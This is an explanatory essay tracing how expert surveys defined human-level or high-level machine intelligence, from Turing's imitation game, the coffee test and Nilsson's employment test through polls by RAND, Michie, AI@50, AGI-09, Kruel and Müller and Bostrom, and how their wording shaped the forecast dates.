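# How expert surveys came to define human-level AI: from early definitions to today's milestone wordings

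## The early definitions and the parts of a survey milestone

Expert surveys on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) ask people who work in the field when machines will match human ability. Researchers have run them since the 1970s, and the results circulate as forecasts of "human-level AI". That term is vague, because people differ enormously in what they can do and machines have long beaten all of them at some things, such as arithmetic. So for each survey, researchers write a short definition of the achievement whose date they want respondents to predict. This definition is called the milestone wording, and it has changed a good deal from survey to survey.

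Two well-known surveys define human-level AI in different words. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts. They reported the answers and the definition they used in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put similar questions to machine-learning researchers. Their survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), kept the earlier survey's term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and started from its definition, but changed nearly every word.

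| Survey | What HLMI means |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Machine intelligence which "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | The point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" |

A system that could handle two-thirds of all professions about as well as an ordinary person, but cost twice the wages it saved, would count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) under the 2012–2013 definition. It would not count under the 2016 definition, and HLMI in that sense might still be decades away. Most of the choices behind these wordings predate the surveys. They come from definitions that judged a machine by its conversation, its success at particular tests or the jobs it could do, and from one sentence in a 1955 research proposal.

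### Conversation: Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. He argued that if the meaning of "think" lies in common usage, the question would have to be settled by "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he called absurd. He was objecting to polling people about what a word means. His objection does not apply to a survey that first defines the term and then asks only when machines will meet the definition, to the extent that the definition succeeds in fixing the meaning.

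Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game for three players. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, Turing gives the woman's part to a man. Most people now use "Turing test" for a simpler version, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human.

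Turing's imitation game is a behavioural test, so only what the machine visibly does counts. It is also broad, because the interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions call for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100, as a person's might be. To do well in the game, the machine has to resemble a person, weaknesses included. Turing noted that a man posing as a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise fail to pass as a man while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what we do. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well. Success would therefore be strong evidence of thinking, even though failure would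 prove little. The survey definitions are also behavioural, but they don't require the machine to resemble a person. A machine that does a job "at least as well" may do it in a conspicuously inhuman way.

Turing also wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no reason to penalize a machine for its looks. In his test, the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations, so a computer could pass without being able to lift a cup.

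In his paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Anyone who wants to run the test needs figures like these, and other people have chosen different ones. *What is AGI?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the likely terms for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, a reward for the first program to pass. The program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation and also interpret sound and pictures, which Turing had excluded, but this version is still called the Turing test.

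### Named tests: coffee and a college degree

Another way to define the goal is with a task-list criterion, which names particular things a machine must do. The MIRI post gives several candidate definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning ability that carries across many kinds of problem. It lists them in what its author thinks is increasing order of difficulty: the Loebner version of the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot college student test and a test based on employment.

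The coffee test began with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted in 2007 that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011) specified the test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The robot starts outside a typical house or apartment. It has to knock, explain itself to a householder with no special knowledge of robots, find the kitchen, find the coffee and equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The task is hard for a robot because no engineer has set it up in advance. Adams, Arel and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could do it in most homes after a week of practice.

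The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test in 2012. In this test, a robot enrols at a human university, takes classes as other students do, and earns its degree. One attraction of the test is that universities already have examiners.

Named tests are easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but a machine may pass one and be able to do little else. Chess is the standard example. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors, in a passage that MIRI quotes, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Computers later beat the best players, but the programs that did so were no use for anything else. A longer list of tests doesn't remove the problem. Adams and colleagues worry about what they call the "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs, one for each task, with a simple harness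 that picks the right one. They would rather set a few dozen related, fairly broad tasks in surroundings the builders don't know beforehand, such as any preschool rather than one particular preschool.

They also think the coffee test would be extremely hard to cheat, because building a robot that learns is the only economical way to cope with so many different kitchens. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering costs, and such predictions have been wrong before. A good example in the MIRI post is Google's early driverless cars, which relied on precise, pre-made maps of almost every road. The author admits that a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a car that capable as a sign of general intelligence, without thinking of this shortcut.

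### Jobs: Simon and Nilsson

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote the most quoted sentence of the third kind, the employment criterion. He predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates the line to 1960, though it is often dated to 1965, the year of Simon's book *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965).

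Simon made his prediction as part of an argument about how people and machines would divide work. He introduced it with the word "technologically" and began the next sentence with "economically". He expected machines to take the tasks where their advantage over people was relatively greatest, and people to keep the rest. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. Langlois (2002) explains it in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* with the example of two office workers, one of whom is better at both management and secretarial work. It may still be more efficient to give the weaker worker all the secretarial work if the stronger worker's lead is larger in management. Simon thought people would keep jobs in rough or irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some unstructured problem solving and services that depend on face-to-face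 contact.

Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like HLMI. That inference is weaker than it seems, because comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even when machines are better at every one of them. But the context does show that Simon was making two separate predictions, one about what machines could do and another about what employers would use them for.

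The computer scientist Nils Nilsson turned the same idea into a test. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, had already described AI by the human tasks it would take over, those that need reasoning, judgment and perception. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", under which "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). Progress is then "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". This measure can record gradual change, such as a rise from 5 to 8 percent over a few years, while Turing's game, as usually played, ends in a pass or a fail.

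Nilsson took his sample of jobs from America's Job Bank, a public list with more than 1,500 entries, according to his lecture slides (Nilsson, 2008, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*). The list includes financial examiner, paralegal, geographer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide and marriage counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of them.

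The MIRI post leans toward Nilsson's test but calls it a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations. In effect, the test compares a machine with the whole workforce.

Adams and colleagues quote Nilsson's objection to reaching the goal with a collection of special-purpose systems. He strongly preferred "general-purpose, educable systems", which would start with a limited set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and which people could then teach to do any of thousands of jobs. But this was advice about research strategy, separate from his measure. The fraction of jobs automated would rise just as fast if a thousand companies each automated one job with a machine that could do nothing else.

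### The Dartmouth conjecture

The remaining source is older than all of these except Turing's paper. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College. They based it on the conjecture, which Müller and Bostrom quote, that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This was a claim about what is possible in principle, and it set no date or standard of performance. The organizers of a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth, held for the project's fiftieth anniversary, nevertheless used it as a survey milestone by asking the AI researchers there when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence.

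### What a wording has to fix

None of these authors was writing a survey question, and each could leave things open that a respondent with a box for a year cannot. There are seven:

- the comparison human, meaning the person a machine must match or beat
- the share of human work that the definition covers
- the unit, which may be the task or the whole occupation
- whether one system must do everything, or many may divide it up
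- cost
- physical work
- feasibility or adoption, that is, whether machines could do the work or employers actually use them for it

| Part | Turing | Coffee and student tests | Simon | Nilsson | Dartmouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison human | A man, of no stated skill | Coffee: open; student: a graduate | "A man" | People who hold the job | Open |
| Share of work | Whatever fits in written conversation | One chore; one degree | Any work | "Most" tasks, or "the jobs" | Every feature of intelligence |
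| Unit | Conversation | Task | Open | Tasks and jobs, both | Mental abilities |
| One system or many | One | One | Open | Open in the test; he preferred one | Open |
| Cost | Open | Open | Separate from capability | Open | Open |
| Physical work | Out | In | In | In | Open |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | Demonstration | Feasibility; adoption apart | Feasibility | Possibility in principle |

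The 2012–2013 wording compares the machine to a typical human, which is unclear for skilled professions. A typical human cannot land an airliner or take out an appendix, so on a literal reading a machine that can do neither would still match a typical human at both jobs. The phrase presumably means a typical pilot and a typical surgeon. The 2016 wording, "human workers", is closer to that meaning, but a respondent still has to guess whether the machine must beat the average worker or the best.

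How much the choice of unit matters depends on the share a definition requires. In the article that proposed the test, Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated", but the test itself counts jobs, not tasks. Machines that could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every occupation, and no more, would easily pass "most tasks" without fully automating a single job. The two units should agree only when the definition covers everything, and Grace and colleagues accordingly described a question about all occupations as "logically similar" to their question about every task. Nilsson's fraction also does not account for how many people hold each job. On a list of job titles, geographer and retail salesperson count for one each, although shops employ vastly more people.

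Grace and colleagues' 2016 definition is looser than Müller and Bostrom's about the number of systems, although it is strict in other respects. Müller and Bostrom defined a single machine intelligence that can carry out most professions, whereas Grace and colleagues wrote "machines", so a separate device for every task would meet their definition.

None of the early tests includes price. The phrase "more cheaply than human workers" adds it but doesn't specify a wage, so if pay falls as machines spread, the cost machines must beat falls too. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by the Foresight Institute, described a firmer threshold, in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to live on. Neither HLMI definition exempts physical work such as roofing and dishwashing, so a respondent who imagines only a very capable computer program is forecasting a different event.

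Both definitions use the word "can", which makes them about feasibility. Nilsson came to the same position partway through his article, when he revised his test. He pointed out that many present-day jobs will vanish before anyone automates them, as making buggy whips did, so he proposed asking "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". That is sensible, but it means employment statistics can't show whether the milestone has been met. People may go on doing work that machines could do, for the reasons Simon gave, so somebody would have to test the machines.

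## Small expert polls before the 2012–2013 questionnaire

Researchers had been asking experts when intelligent machines would arrive for almost fifty years before Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire. These earlier polls were small, and most described the milestone in a single phrase. Most of the wordings below come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list from a research group that collects AI forecasts. Where the pollsters asked for probabilities, the table gives the median year for a 50 percent chance.

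| Poll | Who answered | Milestone wording | Result | Closest early definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1963–1964 | About 15 people on an automation panel | A machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | Probably between 1979 and 2000 | Named tests |
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" | About 50 years away | Turing's game, loosely |
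| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to technology reports | The means exist to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" | 2085 | Dartmouth conjecture, loosely |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 votes at a conference | Machines can "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | More than 50 years, 41%; never, 41% | Dartmouth conjecture, almost word for word |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference | Passing a Turing test; passing a third-grade exam; Nobel-level research | 2040; 2030; 2045 | Turing's game, by name; named tests |
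| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 people at a conference | "human-level machine intelligence" | 2050 | None |
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | 37 interviewees | AI "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 | Named tests, loosely |

### RAND's machine with an IQ above 150

The oldest of these milestones comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) tried to forecast science, automation, war and other matters up to fifty years ahead. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Eighty-two people took part, a little over half of them RAND staff or consultants. The participants formed six panels, each of which went through four rounds.

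One item for the automation panel was a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. Gordon and Helmer added that they meant "comprehend" behavioristically, only as the ability to answer questions printed in English, with or without diagrams. Like Turing's approach, this avoids arguing about whether a machine that gives the right answers really understands them. The milestone is still a named test, though, and lacks the breadth of an open conversation. The item has no source attached.

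Gordon and Helmer listed the panel's items in order of median date. The IQ machine comes after an item dated 1979, and their picture of the year 2000, based on the forecasts, includes "high-IQ machines". The median date for the IQ machine was therefore probably between 1979 and 2000.

This makes the RAND item eight years older than Michie's poll, which Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, treats as the earliest expert survey. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, wrote that Michie's poll came three decades before any other she knew of. But both were looking for questions about human-level AI, and the RAND item arguably isn't one, because a program could score 150, far above the average person, and still be as narrow as a chess program.

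The RAND study is also an early hint of how much wording can matter. Gordon and Helmer suspected that some disagreements came from ambiguous phrasing rather than different views of the future, so they rewrote items between rounds. The science panel's median date for the widespread use of "personality control drugs" was initially 2050. It fell to 2000 after Gordon and Helmer narrowed the item to socially accepted use of nonnarcotic drugs, and to 1983 after they also excluded alcohol and spelled out the purpose of the drugs.

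The full 67 years can't be attributed to wording, because by then the respondents had also seen the group's answers and the panel's membership had changed. Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that more precise wording had narrowed the spread of answers, and they were even less sure that it explained the changes in the median.

Gordon and Helmer also asked for dates in ways that resemble today's surveys. In one early round, they used a fixed-years framing, asking the science panel for the chance that each event would happen in each of several periods. They then calculated when each person's total reached 50 percent. Later they used a fixed-probabilities framing, asking for the years by which the chance would reach 50 and 90 percent. Pollsters asked only for dates in 1972, 2005 and 2006, and did not ask for probabilities again until 2009.

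### Michie's "adult human level"

In 1973 Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, published the results of a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether he ran the poll himself, but archive documents make it fairly clear that he did. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found that Michie handed out the survey at a conference he organized on Lake Como in June 1972, and that the 67 answered the same survey later. In the conference version that Powell quotes, the milestone is intelligence "approximating that of adult humans", which is slightly looser than "at" that level.

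Both phrases are vague. The comparison is with an adult, which rules out a child but doesn't distinguish a shop assistant from a physicist. "Exhibiting" suggests judging a system by its outward behaviour, as in Turing's game. But Michie didn't say what he based the phrase on, and Müller and Bostrom note that he described the poll in one sentence. He could have been far more exact. In 1973 he also listed seven abilities that a working model of an intelligent system would need, including making plans, recovering when a plan fails and learning from past failures. He thought a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for such a system than a trip to the Moon, but the milestone includes neither the abilities nor this example.

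Michie's results have caused some confusion. Müller and Bostrom took five points from his graph and printed them as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so 38 percent of the answers are missing.

The reprinted figures of 18, 19 and 25 are almost certainly head counts, not percentages. Muehlhauser, working from a table in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, gives 27 percent for twenty years or less, 32 percent for twenty to fifty years and 42 percent for longer. If 60 people answered this question, 19 and 25 people would be 32 and 42 percent of them. The first group doesn't fit as well, since 27 percent of 60 is 16 people, not 18, but a difference of two people is easier to explain than percentages that add up to only 62. If the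 figures are head counts, about two in five respondents expected to wait more than fifty years, rather than one in four.

AI Impacts gives the median as fifty years, or 2022, but if the fifty-year answer covered everything between twenty and fifty years, as Muehlhauser reads it, the median respondent could have meant any year from 1992 to 2022. Even so, respondents in most later polls expected a shorter wait, which fits poorly with the common view that early AI researchers were all wild optimists. Grace pointed out in 2015 that almost three-quarters of the predictions had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year deadline has since passed, but the wording "adult human level" provides no way to judge whether those predictions were right.

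Firschein and colleagues also ran their own Delphi study. They drew up a list of products that AI might lead to, and asked experts in the field when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. Michie's question doesn't make this distinction between what machines can do and what people can buy.

### The brain in 2005 and all of intelligence in 2006

Neither Muehlhauser nor AI Impacts knows of another such poll from the next three decades. In 2005, the sociologist William Bainbridge polled 26 contributors to reports on "converging technology", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. He asked when people would have "the computing power and scientific knowledge" to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer was 2085, later than in any other poll in the table. According to AI Impacts, few of the 26 worked in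 AI. Its sample of the contributors included a director at the National Science Foundation and someone from a Hewlett-Packard laboratory.

It is hard to tell how difficult this milestone is. Respondents had to estimate only when the means to build such a machine would exist, so the milestone could be met even if nobody ever built one. But equivalence to a brain would be hard to achieve if the functions include feeling hungry or falling in love, and the wording leaves the choice of functions to the respondent. The nearest early definition is the Dartmouth conjecture, which also covered everything at once and set no task. The resemblance is loose, though, and AI Impacts gives no indication that Bainbridge had the conjecture in mind.

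The poll at AI@50, the 2006 anniversary conference at Dartmouth, borrowed much more plainly from the 1955 proposal. The audience used wireless voting devices to choose the earliest date when machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", which is nearly the proposal's wording. Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results from the organizers, don't mention the similarity when they introduce the poll. AI Impacts gives a shorter version of the question that leaves out learning and barely resembles the proposal.

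Of the 123 votes, 50 were for more than fifty years and another 50 for never. The audience also voted that day on when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 14 percent of those 110 votes were for never, and 46 percent were for some date within fifty years, compared with 19 percent for the question about every aspect of intelligence. This makes it doubtful that the 50 "never" votes meant researchers were rejecting their field's founding idea.

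The two results are not strictly comparable, because understanding something is easier than building it and different people may have voted on each question. But a good deal of the pessimism probably came from the word "every". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays Muehlhauser's suggestion that some people may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. He also thinks many of the voters were probably students. The audience did include graduate students, along with all the living participants of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting.

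### Polls among AGI researchers

From 2009 the pollsters turned to people with a special interest in AGI. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants in the AGI-09 conference, six of them PhD students. They asked about several milestones: passing a Turing test, passing a third-grade exam, which is for children of about nine, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. A fourth was superhuman intelligence, according to a post on the news site Slashdot by destinyland, in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*

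This poll has the most useful design because it asked the same small group, in the same year, to date every milestone, so a change of sample cannot explain the differences. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2030 for the exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for the research. Swapping one plausible idea of human-level AI for another therefore moved the forecast by up to fifteen years. The respondents also expected machines to progress from a nine-year-old's schoolwork to Nobel-winning research in those fifteen years, which is faster than people usually do.

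The Turing test milestone comes explicitly from Turing, but its name does not specify what a machine must do to reach it. AI Impacts notes that people sometimes take "Turing test capable" to mean only holding a normal conversation, and that the 21 respondents may not have had the same thing in mind. According to Müller and Bostrom, Baum and his co-authors assumed that the test captures all of human intelligent behaviour and nothing else. Turing claimed less, since he allowed that a machine might think and still fail the test. The exam and Nobel research milestones are closer to the named tests, and Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test three years later.

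In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled attendees at the Winter Intelligence Conference, and 35 people replied, 41 percent of those asked. The poll asked by what years respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The question as quoted by Müller and Bostrom and by AI Impacts does not define the term, so one respondent could have been thinking of a machine that converses well and another of a machine that does every job in the economy.

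Müller and Bostrom compare the 2011 group's median of 2050 with the AGI-09 results and conclude that the 2011 group was "a bit more guarded", despite a large overlap between the two groups. That may be so, but the two groups answered different questions. The AGI-09 respondents gave 2040 for passing a Turing test, while the 2011 respondents gave 2050 for "human-level" AI, with no definition of the term. If the 2011 group took it to mean more than passing for a person in conversation, they could have held the same views as the 2009 group and still given a date ten years later.

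Alexander Kruel put variants of the same question to 37 people in interviews in 2011 and 2012. The version that AI Impacts prints is so close to Sandberg and Bostrom's that he very likely adapted it from theirs. His main change was to replace human-level AI in general with AI that matches or beats people in four fields (programming, engineering, mathematics and science), though it could be stronger in some than in others. This is the most specific wording of the three, though it doesn't specify which humans. Kruel presumably meant people who work in those fields.

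Among the polls from 2005 onwards, Kruel's median of 2035 is the earliest for anything harder than a third-grade exam. His milestone covers only four fields and doesn't require physical skills such as making coffee. An early date is therefore unsurprising, and AI Impacts thinks machines might well reach this milestone before they are fully human-level. But Kruel also told his interviewees to assume favourable politics and economics, and about half of them worked on AGI, so the limit to four fields doesn't fully explain the early median. His interviews have had more influence than one would expect from their number. Muehlhauser examined a widely used collection of individual AI forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three sets of people, one of which was Kruel's interviewees.

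### Why the dates do not make a trend

Later polls generally gave shorter median waits, but they also surveyed different groups, so the trend may not reflect growing optimism. The median was 80 years in 2005, more than 50 in 2006, 31 for the Turing test in 2009, 39 at the Winter Intelligence Conference and about 24 in Kruel's interviews. Bainbridge asked scientists and officials from many fields, the AI@50 audience was a mixture of academics and students, and the later polls surveyed people with a particular interest in AGI. AI Impacts suspects that AGI researchers lean towards early dates, since optimists are more likely to choose the work and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers may also know the most about the problem, so simply discounting their answers would be a mistake.

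The polls also differed in what they asked. Bainbridge and the AI@50 organizers asked for a prediction, and AI Impacts isn't sure that this means the same as the year for a 50 percent chance. Robin Hanson instead informally asked around ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human abilities in the previous twenty years. About half the answers were between 5 and 10 percent, which at a steady pace puts human-level ability at least two centuries away. The sample is tiny, and when researchers tried similar questions in 2016, AI Impacts found no such long waits at first glance. Still, adding Hanson's result to the list would make experts seem far less confident than before, when only the question had changed.

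Detecting a change of opinion requires asking the same kind of people the same question twice. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, Gordon and Helmer asked their panel on war to estimate the chance of another major war, and found that the estimates had generally fallen. Michie planned a similar comparison for machine intelligence. He gave the participants at Lake Como two copies of his survey, one for the first day and one for the last, but the meeting lasted only five days, so he could only have detected changes over that period.

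The polls are better evidence of how people in and around the field described the goal. They described it in terms of adults, brains, intelligence in all its aspects, exams and prizes. They hardly ever mentioned jobs, although Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" was famous and Nilsson had published his employment test in 2005. The first wording in AI Impacts' list to mention an occupation is Müller and Bostrom's. The RAND automation panel did estimate when office automation would displace a quarter of the work force, but that measures adoption, and machines could reach it without being anywhere near human-level. The closest thing to the later definitions came from one of the 21 respondents at AGI-09, who predicted, in a remark that destinyland quotes, that within thirty years computers would do "virtually all the intellectual work" of trained people "for pennies an hour".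 That prediction includes both a share of work and a price, and no pollster had yet asked about either.

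## The 2012–2013 poll on "most human professions"

Müller and Bostrom brought jobs into expert polling with a one-sentence definition at the top of a short web form. To count as HLMI, a machine had to carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Apart from the definition, the question was nearly the same as one that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had asked at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. Müller and Bostrom kept it similar so that people could compare the answers.

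### Who answered and what dates they gave

The poll covered four groups. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. They were mostly theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI group had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. They mostly did technical work and wanted the field to return to pursuing general intelligence. The EETN group came from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The TOP100 group consisted of the hundred most cited living AI authors, who were older than the average academic and often American.

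| Group | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians. The figure of 170 counts answers, not people, because anyone who belonged to two groups got one questionnaire and was counted in both. AI Impacts' web summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, mistakenly repeats the combined medians in its row for the TOP100, which makes the most-cited researchers look ten years more optimistic about the 50 percent date than they were. Müller and Bostrom posted the paper on a preprint server in August 2025, but all the answers are from 2012 and 2013.

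The AGI group supplied 42 percent of the answers and strongly influenced the combined median of 2040. The other three groups gave a 50 percent chance by 2048 or 2050. The AGI group also had the highest response rate, and Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences it came from. Their abstract gives the result as "2040-2050", which is fairer than the single year.

Respondents could answer "never" for each of the three dates, and the medians exclude those answers. Only 7 respondents chose it for the 50 percent date, too few to matter much, but 28 chose it for the 90 percent date. If those 28 answers counted as later than any year offered, the median of 2075 would be later. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, also thought the medians implied too much confidence that HLMI would arrive, since a 10 percent chance of no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him.

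Some people refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had published a book attacking AI in 1972 and gave a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. He wrote that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". If many sceptics reacted as he did, the poll would lean towards early dates. To check this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for such a bias, though they admitted that the sample was tiny. The bigger problem is that the other 25 still didn't reply, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view is probably among them.

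Tom Ziemke did answer, but objected that most of the form made sense only for people who believe in HLMI. His remark is one of several dozen in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the best record of how respondents understood the wording. Ziemke wanted an option for doubters in the first question, which asked what research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. The question already had one, "No method will ever contribute to this aim". About 18 percent of respondents, or roughly 30 people, ticked it, yet only 7 ticked "never" for the 50 percent date. So more than 20 people apparently said that nothing would ever contribute to HLMI and then either dated it or left the date blank. They may have clicked in haste, or they may have read the option as "no single method", since David Weinbaum commented that no single approach would lead to HLMI. The raw data might have settled this, but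 the poll's results page on the PT-AI site now contains only a reference to the paper.

### Why "high-level" and not "human-level"

Müller and Bostrom gave three reasons for their definition: it rests on behaviour, avoids the general notion of a "human level", and uses a newly coined term.

Because the definition relied on behaviour, it did not require an account of what intelligence is, or of whether anyone can measure it on a single scale. It also excluded consciousness. Caspar Bowden suggested asking instead how long it would be before an AI correctly believed that it had subjective experience. Under the definition, a machine's ability to do an accountant's work counts whether or not it feels anything. Voters at AI@50 had to estimate a date for "every other aspect of human intelligence", and could not be sure that this excluded consciousness.

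As for the second reason, Müller and Bostrom called human-level intelligence "a rather elusive notion that generates resistance". Alexander Kruel met such resistance in his interviews. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2*, he asked four computer scientists when they expected "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Peter Bentley replied that the phrase was largely meaningless, and Nilsson answered only after substituting a question of his own. A reader then advised Kruel to say that he meant a system about as good as humans, "perhaps unevenly", at programming, engineering and research. The last version of Kruel's question, preserved by Gyrodiot (2020) in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, is very close to that advice. Kruel thus replaced the phrase with four technical fields at about the same time as Müller and Bostrom replaced it with professions.

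The poll avoided the expression "human-level AI" because experts objected to it, but similar wording returned in accounts of the results. In their conclusion, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts expect AI to reach "overall human ability" by 2040–50, although a machine that could do 60 percent of professions would arguably have met their definition. Bostrom repeated the definition in his book but spelled out HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", and AI Impacts followed him. Readers of the book or of AI Impacts would think the experts had predicted when human-level AI would arrive.

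Müller and Bostrom intended the new term to keep respondents from associating the poll with a particular camp. For the same reason, they wanted to avoid "artificial general intelligence", "singularity" and even "artificial intelligence". But they titled the form "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and their letter to the TOP100 announced that the results would go into a book called *Superintelligence*. Several respondents wrote about "AGI" in their comments, and Marios Daoutis wrote "AI (or HLMI as it is mentioned in this questionnaire)". The new term probably did little to disguise the subject, but it gave the definition a name with no earlier meanings.

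### The definition phrase by phrase

In the questionnaire's opening words, "one that can carry out", "one" suggests a single machine. An anonymous respondent asked whether a system built specially for one profession would qualify, or whether it had to be able to learn a profession as people do. If a specially built system qualified, this person wasn't sure whether machines had already reached the target. J. Mark Bishop allowed that machines might master several tightly specified professions separately, but he couldn't see one machine mastering most professions simultaneously, and he said this forced him to answer "never". The two respondents may have reached such different answers from the same wording without disagreeing much about the technology.

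Even if a single machine must do everything, it need not be generally intelligent. Another respondent pointed out that it could combine narrow techniques, such as one for medical diagnosis and another for legal work, modelled on Watson, the IBM program that had beaten champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This is the "big switch statement" that worried Adams and colleagues, and the definition does not exclude it. Pei Wang, by contrast, thought that a generally intelligent system might never match people in most professions, because its experience would be so different from a person's. If both were right, HLMI and general intelligence could each arrive without the other.

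Respondents also had to decide whether the machine needed a body. Bowden wondered whether the definition presupposed androids, since software could be an ordinary accountant, doctor or lawyer but not a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras supposed that physical activities did count. When the first question asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, only 4 percent chose robotics and 35 percent chose "embodied systems", so at least three in five chose neither. This suggests that most respondents were not picturing nurses and plumbers, but the evidence is weak, because someone could expect robots to be necessary and still think that the hard part lies elsewhere.

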